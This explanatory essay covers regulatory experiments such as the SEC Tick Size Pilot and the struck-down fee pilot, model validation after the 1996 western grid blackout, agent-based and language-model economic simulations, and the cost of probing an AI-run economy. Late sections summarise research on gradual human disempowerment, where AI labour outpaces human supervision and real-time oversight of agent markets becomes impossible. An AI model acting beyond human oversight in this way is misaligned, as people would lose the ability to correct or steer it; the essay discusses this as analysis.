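The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has tried to learn the effects of its rules by changing them for some stocks and not others. One such experiment ran from 2016 to 2018, and a court stopped another before it began. The SEC has an advantage over a central bank, which sets one interest rate for a whole country, because thousands of stocks trade under the SEC's rules and it can compare groups of them at the same time.

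### Five cents instead of one

On a stock exchange, traders post prices at which they will buy or sell. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price is the *spread*, and the number of shares on offer at those prices is the *depth*. The smallest allowed step between prices is the *tick*. Most US stocks priced above a dollar have a one-cent tick. *Market makers* are firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day and earn the spread.

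In 2012 Congress told the SEC to study whether one-cent price increments, or ticks, were hurting smaller companies. Some legislators thought that ticks this small left market makers too little profit to make trading these companies' shares worthwhile, and that this discouraged firms from going public. The SEC reported to Congress that year, and in 2014 ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to design a test, the Tick Size Pilot.

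The pilot began in October 2016 and lasted two years. It raised the tick to five cents for about 1,200 randomly chosen stocks of companies worth $3 billion or less, while about 1,400 similar stocks kept the one-cent tick as a control group. The 1,200 were split into three groups of about 400:

- In the first group, traders had to quote prices in five-cent steps but could still trade at prices in between.
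- In the second, most trades also had to take place at five-cent steps.
- In the third, a venue that was not displaying the best price generally could not match it either, which pushed trading onto the exchanges.

Rindi and Werner (2017), in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot*, compared the eight weeks before the change with eight weeks after it. They subtracted the change in the control stocks from the change in the test stocks, to remove whatever affected the whole market. Nearly all the effects came from the quoting rule that the three groups shared:

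| Effect of the five-cent quoting rule | All test stocks | Stocks with a spread of 5 cents or less before | Stocks with a spread of 10 cents or more before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted spread | +1.45 cents (17%) | +3.19 cents (112%) | −2.60 cents (−12%) |
| Effective spread | +1.75 cents (46%) | +2.31 cents (128%) | hardly any change |
| Depth at the best prices | +2,176 shares (275%) | +3,450 shares (326%) | +456 shares (82%) |

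The *effective spread* measures trading costs using the prices investors actually get, since many trades happen at prices better than the quoted ones. A buyer pays half of it, so an extra 1.75 cents adds about $8.75 to the cost of buying 1,000 shares. The exchanges also estimated the extra cost at a little over $8 in their official assessment, which Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2018) summarises.

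Most of the increase in depth was a rearrangement rather than a benefit, because offers that had stood at five different one-cent steps now stood together at one. According to the exchanges' assessment, the number of shares on offer within 20 cents of the best price was about the same in the first two test groups as in the control group, and trading volume did not rise in any of the three test groups.

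SEC economists reached a similar view in *Tick Size Pilot Plan Threshold Analysis* (Hu, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). They matched each test stock with its ten most similar control stocks and looked for a price, company size, trading volume or earlier spread above which a wider tick helped. They found none, and concluded that the few improvements were essentially random. They judged this largely by eye from plots, so they could have missed a modest gain such as the narrower quoted spreads in the last column of the table. But a modest gain for a minority of stocks would do little to justify a five-cent tick.

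### The bill for the pilot

Pragma's *Tick Size Pilot* (2018) estimates that the pilot cost investors over $300 million between January 2017 and mid-June 2018, and that the total could exceed $350 million by the end. Pragma sells trading algorithms to the long-term investors who were paying more, such as pension funds and mutual funds. It compared several hundred thousand of its clients' orders in test and control stocks. For stocks priced between $10 and $20, orders in test stocks cost an extra 0.061% of their value. To estimate the cost across the whole market, Pragma assumed that investors like its clients account for about half of all trading.

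The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If the true share were three quarters, the same method would give about $525 million. Pragma's algorithm also tries to save money by waiting in the queue at the best price, and the pilot made those queues much longer, so its clients may have been hurt more than other investors. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the first three months and any harm to the control stocks.

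The figure also doesn't measure what the economy lost, because the investors' extra costs must have gone to market makers, as Pragma itself says. Rindi and Werner estimate that market makers' trading margins rose by about 40%. A full account would treat this money as a transfer and include any benefits it bought, such as better service for small companies. The flat trading volumes suggest that those benefits were small.

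Citadel Securities also judged that the wider tick was not worth its cost to investors, though it gave no total for that cost. As a market maker, it was among those that gained from wider spreads. It still had an interest in the outcome, because the rule for the third group restricted off-exchange trading, which is how firms like it fill many small investors' orders.

The trade publication Markets Media called the pilot a "costly failure" in *Lessons from the Tick Size Pilot*. Whether that is fair depends on what the SEC would have done without the pilot. On Pragma's figures, the wider tick cost investors about $200 million a year for 1,200 stocks, so applying it to all 2,600 stocks in the experiment would have cost about $430 million a year. If the pilot prevented such a rule, the savings covered its $350 million cost to investors in about ten months. If the SEC would never have adopted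 the rule, investors paid that amount to confirm what critics had predicted.

The SEC could probably have found the main result at lower cost. Using a quarter of the stocks would have doubled the standard errors and cut the cost by about three quarters, and a 46% increase in trading costs would very likely still have been visible. The pilot also ran for another year after Rindi and Werner published their results in September 2017, using data only up to December 2016. Operators who probe a power grid stop as soon as the test causes trouble, but nobody had agreed beforehand on a result that would end the pilot early.

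### When the control group changes too

Comparing test stocks with control stocks works only if changing the rules for one stock doesn't affect the others. Statisticians call such spillovers *interference*, and Rindi and Werner found signs of it. Effective spreads in the control stocks, whose rules had not changed, widened by 0.53 cents, or 13%. Rindi and Werner suggest that some market makers left the control stocks for the more profitable test stocks, which weakened competition in the control stocks.

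If that is right, the comparison understates the harm. The effective spread of the test stocks rose by 1.75 cents more than that of the control stocks, and by about 2.28 cents in all. A five-cent tick for every stock might have been even worse, because there would have been no one-cent stocks to draw extra market makers from. But interference is hard to prove, since the control stocks could have changed for other reasons, such as the US presidential election of November 2016, which fell within the second of the two periods that Rindi and Werner compared. Over the longer period to December 2017, the exchanges' assessment found that effective spreads in the control group fell by 5%. This suggests that any spillover was temporary or that something else caused the early widening.

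Interference can produce much larger errors when buyers compete for a limited supply, as on ride-hailing apps. Suppose a town has 100 potential riders and 60 cars in a given hour. At the normal fare, half the riders ask for a car, so there are 50 rides. A discount for everybody raises requests to 80, but there are only 60 cars, so the true effect of the discount is 10 extra rides.

Now suppose the company tests the discount on 50 randomly chosen riders. They make 40 requests and the other 50 riders make 25, so there are 65 requests for 60 cars. If the app serves all requests with equal probability, the discounted riders get about 37 rides and the others get 23. Scaled up to the whole town, the difference of 14 rides becomes 28 extra rides, almost three times the true effect. The discounted riders gain about 12 rides, about 2 of them taken from the other riders and 10 in cars that would otherwise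 have stood idle. A discount for everybody would spread the same 10 cars over twice as many riders.

Online marketplaces avoid this by giving everyone who competes with each other the same treatment. In a *switchback* experiment, the company gives the discount to the whole town in some randomly chosen hours and to nobody in the others. It then counts 60 rides in the discount hours and 50 in the others, which correctly measures the discount's effect. It can also give the discount in some randomly chosen towns and not in others.

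Both designs reduce the number of independent comparisons. A rainstorm raises demand across the whole town, so two weeks of hourly data may provide little more than 336 independent observations, however many people ride. Effects can also carry over from one hour to the next if a busy hour leaves cars in the wrong places. The company can use longer blocks of time or discard the start of each, but six-hour blocks would leave only 56 in two weeks. Similarly, effects can spread between regions when drivers cross from one town to another.

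Neither design would have suited the Tick Size Pilot. The stock market is national, so there are no separate regions to compare. If the tick were five cents on some days and one cent on others, many investors would wait for the one-cent days, and the experiment would mostly measure their willingness to wait.

### The experiment that the court stopped

The other experiment concerned the fees exchanges charge. On most US exchanges, a trader who accepts a posted price pays a fee, which the SEC capped in 2005 at 0.3 cents a share. The exchange passes most of this fee on as a *rebate* to the trader who posted the price and keeps about 0.02 cents. Critics argue that brokers may send customers' orders wherever the rebates are highest or the fees lowest, even if another exchange would serve the customer better. Defenders say rebates encourage traders to post better prices.

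In December 2018 the SEC adopted the Transaction Fee Pilot to collect evidence on this dispute. For one or two years, it would have lowered the cap to 0.1 cents for 730 randomly chosen stocks and banned rebates for another 730. The New York Stock Exchange and other exchanges sued, and on 16 June 2020 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit struck the pilot down in *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

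The SEC relied on its general power to make rules that are "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the securities laws. The judges replied that this phrase does not authorise every rule an agency finds useful. The SEC had taken no position on whether fees and rebates did any harm, and it had no particular rule in mind to test. It defined success as an outside shock to the market big enough to produce measurable responses. The judges called the pilot a "one-off" regulation and wrote that "rules are not adopted in search of regulatory problems to solve". The SEC also conceded that the pilot might raise investors' costs and harm competition, although the law forbids the agency to burden competition unnecessarily.

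The SEC argued that it could only guess at the pilot's effects without data from the pilot. Engineers in the same position run a rough test first, but under the court's reasoning even a rough test would be unlawful unless the agency had identified a problem to solve.

The judges did not ban experiments altogether. They distinguished the fee pilot from a two-year trial of a new telegram service, which the court had allowed in an earlier case because it tested a feasible answer to a known problem. They also accepted the exchanges' point that Congress had required the Tick Size Pilot. That contrast is weaker than it sounds, since Congress had asked for a study and the SEC had delivered a report two years before it ordered the pilot. One judge agreed with striking down the fee pilot but thought that the SEC may run experimental pilots without specific permission from Congress if it explains the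 problem better (Sherry 2020, *Court vacates SEC's NMS transaction fee pilot*).

### The same cap without a test

In 2024 the SEC lowered the cap from 0.3 to 0.1 cents for every stock priced at a dollar or more, and cut the tick to half a cent for many of them. This time it ran no pilot. The exchanges sued again, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against them in *Cboe Global Markets, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025).

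The exchanges pointed out that in 2019 the SEC had said it could not predict whether lower fees would raise or lower investors' costs, but now claimed to know. The judges doubted that this was a change of position, because the SEC had wanted more information and made its decision after gathering studies and comments. It also had a new reason to act, since a fee of 0.3 cents would distort prices that move in steps of half a cent. The judges held that an agency may rely on basic economic theory and has no general duty to carry out empirical studies.

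The SEC's theory is that prices adjust to offset lower fees and rebates. Suppose a seller posts a price of $10. Under the old cap, the buyer pays 1,000.30 cents including the fee, and the seller receives 1,000.28 cents including the rebate. If the fee falls to 0.10 cents and the rebate to 0.08, the seller can raise the price to 1,000.20 cents, and the buyer pays and the seller receives the same amounts as before. Nobody can post that price when the tick is half a cent, so the offset can hold only on average. The SEC cited data consistent with its theory, but the pilot would have tested it directly.

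Oddly, the two rulings bar the SEC from trying a cap of 0.1 cents on 730 stocks to see what happens, but let it impose the same cap on all of them permanently. The legal difference is that in 2024 the SEC said what problem it was solving. This distinction gives an uncertain regulator a reason to sound more certain than it is. It also rules out acting purely to learn, but leaves room for a trial of a rule the agency already has grounds to propose.

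The 2024 rule remains unsettled. The SEC postponed its compliance deadlines two weeks after the ruling (Perera, 2025, *SEC Extends Fee Cap Compliance Dates After DC Circ. Ruling*). In June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the rule that requires exchanges to honor better prices on other exchanges (Newsfile, 2026, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Regulation NMS Rules 611 and 610(e)*). The judges had cited that rule as one reason for capping fees, since investors who must trade at the best price cannot avoid the exchange that displays it.

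Some firms have asked for an experiment. Citadel Securities' *Appropriately Calibrating Tick Sizes and Access Fees* (2026) proposes replacing the 2024 rule with a two-year pilot on 60 heavily traded stocks, half of them with a half-cent tick and a fee cap of 0.15 cents. To keep the pilot from being struck down in court as the fee pilot was, the SEC would use its explicit power to order the exchanges to act jointly, as it did for the Tick Size Pilot. It could end the test early if it did harm. Citadel Securities is a market maker, and the proposal would spare it narrower ticks on most stocks for at least two years. With 30 stocks in each group, the standard errors would be about four and a half times those from one group of the Tick Size Pilot, if the stocks varied as much, so the pilot could detect only large effects.

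The SEC can also experiment by lifting rules. Mondaq's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* describes a five-year exemption, granted in September 2026, that lets certain new venues trade *tokenised* shares, which are recorded on a blockchain. Participation is voluntary, so the exemption raises fewer questions about authority and consent. But the firms that volunteer will differ from those that don't, and without random assignment the SEC will struggle to separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of those differences.

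### From stocks to a whole economy

Stocks are unusually easy to experiment on because one agency writes the rules, computers record every trade, and prices respond within seconds. Even so, the Tick Size Pilot could not show whether wider ticks would persuade more companies to go public, which was the question that had led Congress to ask for a study. The SEC could randomise only companies that were already listed. A company deciding whether to list cares about how its shares will trade over decades, and it can learn little about that from a two-year change in the tick. An experiment with a tax or credit rule has the same problem if the rule's benefits depend on people believing that it will last.

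Interference is also harder to avoid in a whole economy. If a government subsidised wages in randomly chosen firms, those firms would hire workers away from the others, and the comparison would count the transferred jobs as new ones. Subsidising wages across whole regions would reduce this error, but workers and goods cross regional borders, and a country has only a few dozen regions. The comparison would also miss national effects, as the regional Phillips curves do.

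## Can a simulation replace experiments on the real economy?

A government could test a new tax on a simulated economy first. It could run the simulation with and without the tax, so it would need no control group, and nobody would lose money if the tax turned out badly. But the result would depend on whether the simulation's builders included the relevant parts of the economy and modeled them correctly.

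### What a digital twin adds

A *digital twin* is a simulation of one particular real system that its operators keep up to date with measurements. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, presented a fuller definition in December 2023. According to *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a twin imitates the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system, takes in new data from it, can make predictions and informs decisions. The committee considers it essential that measurements correct the model and that the model's predictions change how people or machines run the system. For example, an ordinary simulation might describe a type of aircraft engine, while a twin would describe the engine on one aircraft, including its wear, and the airline would use it to schedule repairs.

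An indirect adaptive controller also updates a model from data and then acts on it, so a twin has the same weakness when the data cannot determine a parameter. Suppose a central bank offsets swings in demand so well that the slope of the Phillips curve cannot be estimated from its records. The builders of its twin then have to assume a slope. If they assume 0.05, a simulated boom of two points of output raises inflation by 0.1 points, and if they assume 0.3, by 0.6 points. Both versions keep fitting the statistics after every update, because unobserved cost shocks can account for the difference.

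Running the twin more often does not reduce the uncertainty about the real economy. If random shocks give simulated inflation a standard deviation of half a point between runs, the average of 10,000 runs has a standard error of 0.005 points. That error applies only to the twin, and the real effect could still be six times larger or smaller. The National Academies distinguish *verification*, checking that a program solves its equations correctly, from *validation*, checking that the equations represent the real system well enough for the intended use. More runs help only with verification.

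### The blackout that the planners' model missed

On 10 August 1996 the power grid of western North America broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) reconstructs the event. Several lines were already out of service when a heavily loaded one near Portland sagged toward a tree and short-circuited. About five minutes later, 13 generators at the McNary dam began to shut down one after another, and power started to swing between north and south. A little over a minute after that, the lines to California disconnected.

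Kosterev and his co-authors ran the same sequence through the region's standard planning model, which utilities had assembled from their own data, and the simulated swings died out. Engineers at Powertech Labs, a consultancy that also studied the event, put the model's damping at 8.1%, which makes each swing about 40% smaller than the one before. On the real grid, the swings stayed the same size at first, then grew by about 18% each time, and by the end were growing by 62% each time.

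Kosterev and colleagues corrected the model in five places:

- Planners had given the direct-current line between Oregon and southern California simplified controls that held its power constant. The real line began to swing as voltages fell, so the new model included all its converters and their controls.
- Automatic controls had replaced the lost generation with power from dams farther up the Columbia River, which put more strain on the lines. Planners normally left these controls out.
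- The old model assumed that large steam turbines would increase their output when the grid's frequency fell. Many did not.
- Power plants on the lower Columbia had supported the voltage less than the model assumed.
- Much of the demand on that hot Saturday came from motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps, which respond to voltage differently from the loads in the model.

Before they changed the loads, the simulated swings still had more damping than the real ones. Afterwards the two were close:

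| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Corrected model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swings begin | 0.266 cycles per second, 0% | 0.247 cycles per second, 0% |
| After the dams raise their output | 0.242, −2.66% | 0.237, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217, −7.62% | 0.208, −6.35% |

### Two models that fit the same event

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the engineers adjusted the model until it reproduced the recordings they then compared it with. Powertech's engineers also reproduced the growing swings, using a different model with no motors. In their model, the direct-current line was not a fundamental cause, and the instability would have occurred even with much healthier voltages. They concluded that retuning the stabilisers at three plants in southern California would have prevented it. In the model of Kosterev and colleagues, a different repair would have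 prevented the blackout, namely adding capacitors to support the voltage and strengthen the link between north and south.

Kosterev and colleagues objected that Powertech had chosen its load settings to produce the instability, without regard to what customers were using. That is a good reason to prefer the Kosterev group's model, but it does not settle the role of the direct-current line. The *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* from PNNL, a US government laboratory, calls that an open issue. Part of the evidence came from small timing differences between recordings, but the recording equipment could delay one channel by up to half a second relative to another, more than a tenth of a swing. PNNL adds that engineers had met this ambiguity many times. After a test in 1977, for example, they matched the grid's response with physically unrealistic parameters and then equally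 well with realistic ones.

It recommends calibrating against many disturbances, many signals and deliberate tests, since a model fitted to one disturbance will probably miss others. An interim load model later missed disturbances it had not been fitted to, according to *Power System Model Validation* (2010) by NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America. Engineers had adjusted the model's share of motors to fit both the 1996 blackout and an oscillation in August 2000. When short circuits in southern California and Florida made air conditioners stall, the voltage took seconds to recover, but in simulations with the interim model it recovered at once.

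Models also become less accurate as the grid changes. Allen and Kosterev (2013) warn in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* that small discrepancies accumulate until they matter. Engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration have compared plant owners' models with recordings of real disturbances. In their experience, 60 to 70% of the models did not accurately predict the plant's behaviour, according to Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues (2014) in *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data*.

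Electricity demand is harder to model than power plants, which are machines with known physics. It is also the part of the grid that most resembles an economy, since it depends on what millions of people switch on. A presentation from NASPI (2013), a group that promotes synchronised grid measurements, says that engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events, but that such models predict future responses "only in principle, and not in detail".

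### Simulating an economy person by person

An *agent-based model* simulates individual people, firms and banks, each following simple rules, and adds up what they do to get national totals. Modellers *calibrate* it by choosing parameters that make it agree with data. For a long time they mostly adjusted these models until the output showed familiar patterns, such as irregular booms and busts. Critics objected that models with so many parameters could match any pattern.

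Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, tried to answer this criticism with a model of Austria that has one agent for each of its 8.8 million inhabitants and half a million businesses. They took most of the numbers directly from official statistics instead of adjusting them. The number of firms in each of 62 industries comes from business records, and each tax rate is the tax collected divided by the income or sales it applied to. In each simulated quarter, firms plan to produce last quarter's demand plus the growth they expect. Households try to spend a fixed fraction of their expected income, and buyers and sellers find each other partly at random. A firm that goes bankrupt may harm its workers, suppliers and bank.

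They set the model to match the economy in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019, ran it forward 500 times from each, and compared the average forecasts with what happened. The table shows the typical error for GDP, in percent, calculated from their results:

| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 12 quarters ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-based | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |
| Growth predicted from last quarter's growth alone | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
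| Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| Vector autoregression with long-run relations between variables | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |

In forecasts three years ahead, the agent-based model's error is half that of the ordinary vector autoregression, but about the same as that of a formula with two coefficients. Its improvement on the vector autoregression is not statistically significant at any horizon, which is unsurprising because ten years contain only about three separate three-year periods. The forecasts also use revised statistics that nobody had at the time. Poledna and colleagues claim only that their model can compete with the standard ones. Few earlier agent-based models had been tested this way, so this is progress, but the test covers forecasts and not the effects of policy.

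Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, rebuilt the Austrian model and adapted it to Italy. They confirmed that the model forecasts about as well as basic econometric models. They also varied the number of agents in the Austrian version from one per 100,000 people or firms to one per person or firm, and the accuracy did not change. They attribute this to agents who are too alike and too well coordinated. In their view, the model works mainly as a conventional forecasting model, and the detailed data contribute little.

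The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about whether the individual agents behave realistically, which matters for predicting the effects of many policies. Suppose that poorer and richer households each receive half of national income, and that total spending is 90% of income. Poorer households might spend all their income and richer ones 80%, or both might spend 90%. Both versions fit the statistics equally well if the shares of income stay the same. But moving €1 billion from richer to poorer households raises spending by €200 million in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second. In the Austrian model, every household plans to spend the same fraction of its income, about 94%, so such a transfer cannot change planned spending. That result would come from the assumption, and simulating 8.8 million agents would not make it more reliable.

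The same applies to expectations. The Austrian agents forecast growth and inflation from past figures, so an announced policy doesn't affect their forecasts until it changes those figures. This fixed forecasting rule is open to the Lucas critique.

### Language models in place of people

Some researchers replace the fixed rules with *language models*, programs trained on large amounts of text, and ask them to decide as a particular person would. These agents can respond to an announcement because they can read it. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) had them forecast prices in simulated markets and compared the results with laboratory experiments on people. In some of these markets a high forecast pushes the price up, as with shares, and in others it pushes the price down, as when farmers who expect a high price plant too much. The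 agents reproduced the broad difference between the two kinds of market, but only with a memory of three past periods and a setting that made their answers more random. Even then, they behaved more alike than people do.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found the same lack of variety in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. They built a language-model twin of each member of a US survey panel from that person's earlier answers, then compared twins and people in 19 new studies. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but their correlation with the people's answers averaged only about 0.2. This can happen because if three quarters of people would accept an offer, a twin that always accepts is right 75% of the time but can't predict who would refuse. Agents given only a person's demographic details were as accurate as the twins. The twins also worked better for people with more education and higher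 incomes, so they may be least reliable for the people many social policies are meant to help.

Too little variety among a simulation's agents can reverse its result. Suppose a rumour makes 10% of a bank's customers withdraw their money, and each of the others follows once the share who have withdrawn passes a personal threshold. If these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 60%, the share who have withdrawn grows from 10% to 25%, 48%, 81% and then 100%. If a simulation instead spreads the thresholds evenly between 25% and 35%, the average is still 30%, but nobody follows the first 10% and the bank survives.

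Other studies check the agents against theory instead of people. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate up to 100 workers, with incomes and backgrounds drawn from US census statistics, and had another model design their income tax. Its tax schedules gave the simulated workers higher welfare than a standard formula from economic theory, but real workers may adjust their hours differently. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may imitate people better. In markets where AI agents already make the decisions, researchers can put the same agents into the simulation and don't need to imitate people.

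### What simulation does well

Simulation is most useful when every model that fits the data gives the same answer. In the example with two kinds of household, a plan to raise spending by moving €1 billion from poorer to richer households fails in every version where the poorer spend at least as large a share of their income, so the government can drop the plan without a trial. But simulations can also wrongly reject an option. From about 1985, models of the western grid predicted dangerous oscillations at 0.7 cycles per second, so operators limited the power they sent between Arizona and California. The same models understated the risk of the slower swings that caused the 1996 blackout.

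Simulations can also show which real test would be most informative, by finding one for which the models that fit the data make different predictions. Giving a random sample of households a payment in proportion to their income would not help here, because half the money would go to each group and both versions predict that households would spend 90% of the total. If only poorer households receive a payment, of €100 each, the versions predict extra spending of €100 and €90 per household. If spending has a standard deviation of €200 between households, separating these predictions by four standard errors takes 12,800 households with the payment and as many without. With payments of €500, the predictions are €50 apart, and 512 households with the payment and 512 without are enough. The larger payments cost €256,000 in total and the smaller ones €1.28 million, although people may spend a smaller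 share of a larger sum.

Grid engineers have used mismatches in the same way. By the early 2000s, their simulations regularly underestimated how far the grid's frequency dropped when a power plant failed. In May 2001 they switched off automatic generation control across the western grid and cut generation at the Grand Coulee and Hoover dams. The test showed that many thermal plants in the south did not respond to a fall in frequency, and planners changed their models accordingly.

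For an economic policy, the steps from simulation to wider use could be:

1. Build several simulations with different mechanisms that all fit the records, and drop any policy that fails in all of them.
2. Use the simulations to predict events that played no part in their calibration, and publish the predictions before the results are known.
3. Run a small randomised trial where the remaining simulations disagree most, with a maximum size and a stopping rule agreed beforehand. If the participants compete with other people for jobs or goods, treat whole towns or regions.
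4. Discard the simulations that the trial contradicts. If it contradicts all of them, look for a missing mechanism before adjusting any numbers.
5. Extend the policy in stages and compare each stage with its prediction, because changes in national wages, prices and expectations may appear only at a large scale.

Since small trials miss these national effects, some uncertainty remains until the last stage.

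Regulators can also limit what people may do based on a model until the model has been shown to be accurate. After the 1996 blackout, operators cut the maximum power on the lines between California and Oregon from 4,800 to 3,200 MW. One of the main conditions for restoring the old limit was a simulation that matched the recorded disturbance, which took about 18 months, according to NERC. A stricter condition would have required the model to predict a disturbance that the engineers had not used to build it.

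## What would it cost and risk to probe an economy run by AI?

In a hypothetical economy where AI agents made most decisions about prices, production, credit and trade, people would sometimes need to know how the economy would respond to a new tax or a failed bank. As in today's economies, records of ordinary operation might not show this, so someone might want to disturb the economy and watch what happened. The main difference is that AI agents could react within hours to changes that people take months to absorb.

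### How much AI decides now

About 19.8% of US firms used AI in early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14% in retail. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same survey, found that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

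Software that acts on its own is even rarer. In a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of its small-business programme, 86% used AI but only 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*. These owners are much keener on AI than the average owner, so the national share of firms using agents is probably lower.

Few shoppers let an agent spend their money. Around Black Friday 2026, agents placed orders at 55% of the retailers that the fraud-prevention company Accertify examined, but they made well under 1% of all purchases, according to Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* reports a Salesforce estimate that about 8% of shoppers have ever let an agent buy for them. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast that agents will complete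 $1.44 billion of US retail sales from start to finish in 2026.

Some much larger figures count sales that AI influenced, though a person may still have made the purchase. Salesforce predicted that AI would "influence" $75.8 billion of online sales in the week of Black Friday, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. Sources also disagree on whether that influence raises or lowers sales. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports Adobe's finding that visitors sent by AI services were 72% more likely to buy than others on Cyber Monday, but Quantum Metric found that such visitors bought less often than average in the five days before it.

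The closest thing to an economy at machine speed is programs making tiny payments to each other. Coin-Turk reports that agents made 68.3 million payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, totaling only $3.7 million, an average of about five cents.

### Why the question comes up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy without any sudden takeover. The economy now serves people largely because it depends on them as workers and customers. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. As AI improves, firms would come under pressure to hand over decisions to it, and those that insisted on strict human oversight would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for people to supervise closely. Output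 might keep growing while more and more of it went to purposes nobody wanted.

If the argument is right, healthy GDP figures would not reveal the problem. Existing estimates of how households and firms respond to policy would also be out of date, because AI agents would have taken over their decisions. These inferences from the argument explain why someone might want to test whether such an economy still responded to human instructions.

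In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade in linked digital markets, which they call a *sandbox economy*. Its *permeability* is how much it and the ordinary economy affect each other. Unless something changes, they expect a vast and permeable sandbox to emerge by accident. They warn that real-time human oversight will often be impossible, and that nobody may be able to see the state of the whole system because its agents belong to many users and organisations.

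These forecasts are open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Agents also make only a small share of purchases today, which is a reason to doubt that an AI-run economy is close but is weak evidence about the longer term.

### Markets of agents in the laboratory

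In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which language-model agents acted for both customers and businesses. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent received a request, such as a dish at a restaurant with live music. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the requested items if it met every requirement, and zero if it didn't. The customer's gain was this value minus the price paid.

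When the agents received a short list of the best matches, some models came close to the highest possible total gain. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' gains fell by 4% to 65%, depending on the model.

Every model also favoured whichever offer arrived first. Agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although in the mildest case it was about 4.5 times. An economist who tested such a market by cutting a slow seller's price would see almost no extra sales and might conclude that customers do not care about price, when the agents had just not waited for the cheaper offer. That conclusion would be wrong as soon as a newer model compared offers.

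The agents in this market did not learn from one purchase to the next, the customers and businesses were invented, and the models date from 2025. These limits make the experiment weak evidence about how a lasting market of agents would behave, though it is still good evidence that agents can share a strange bias.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods. In December 2025, Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend in an office market where no human could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

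Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and the same goods. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The average price was about $20. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. In this market, the model mattered more than the instructions, so replacing the model could change the market's behaviour even if people's goals stayed the same.

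### From centuries to weeks

Measuring the slope of the Phillips curve to within 0.05 with 0.25-point probes would take 1,600 quarterly observations, or 400 years. The table shows how long it would take if responses settled faster, or if the experimenter could randomise separately in 50 markets.

| Time for a response to settle | One market | 50 separate markets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 400 years | 8 years |
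| A day | 4.4 years | 32 days |
| An hour | 67 days | 32 hours |

The length of a test matters because the agents change. Anthropic ran its market in December 2025 and by 24 April 2026 was calling Opus 4.5 its "then-frontier" model, so the model had been superseded within five months. That is one example from one company, and many users keep older models for longer. But if agents changed models every five months, a 4.4-year test would span about ten changes, and its early data would describe agents that no longer existed. A 67-day test would take almost half of one five-month period, leaving about three months to apply the result. Randomising across 50 markets would leave nearly all five months.

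Faster probing also reduces harm that builds up steadily over time. A price that is wrong for an hour does about 1/2,200 as much of this damage as one that is wrong for a quarter. But 1,600 probes do the same damage at any speed if the harm comes from each change, as when a wrong price triggers an irreversible sale.

Today's agent-run retail market has sales of $1.44 billion a year, or about $260 million in 67 days. A probe that randomly raised or lowered every price by 1% over that period would move about $2.6 million between buyers and sellers, half in each direction. If agents handled a thousand times as much trade, the same probe would move $2.6 billion. Gains and losses would roughly cancel overall, but not for each person.

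These estimates are probably optimistic. Hourly figures tend to be noisier than quarterly ones, and noise three times as large requires nine times as many observations, which would turn 67 days into about 600. Agents may change prices in seconds, but factories still take months to build and crops a season to grow. An experimenter could therefore learn quickly how agents bargain, but would need much longer to learn how an interest rate affects the number of houses.

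### What would make probing cheaper

Agents keep records of what they do. With complete logs, an experimenter would know every offer an agent received, including those it rejected, whereas economic statistics usually include only sales. This would remove some of the ambiguity in the Phillips curve data, where economists must guess at cost shocks that nobody recorded.

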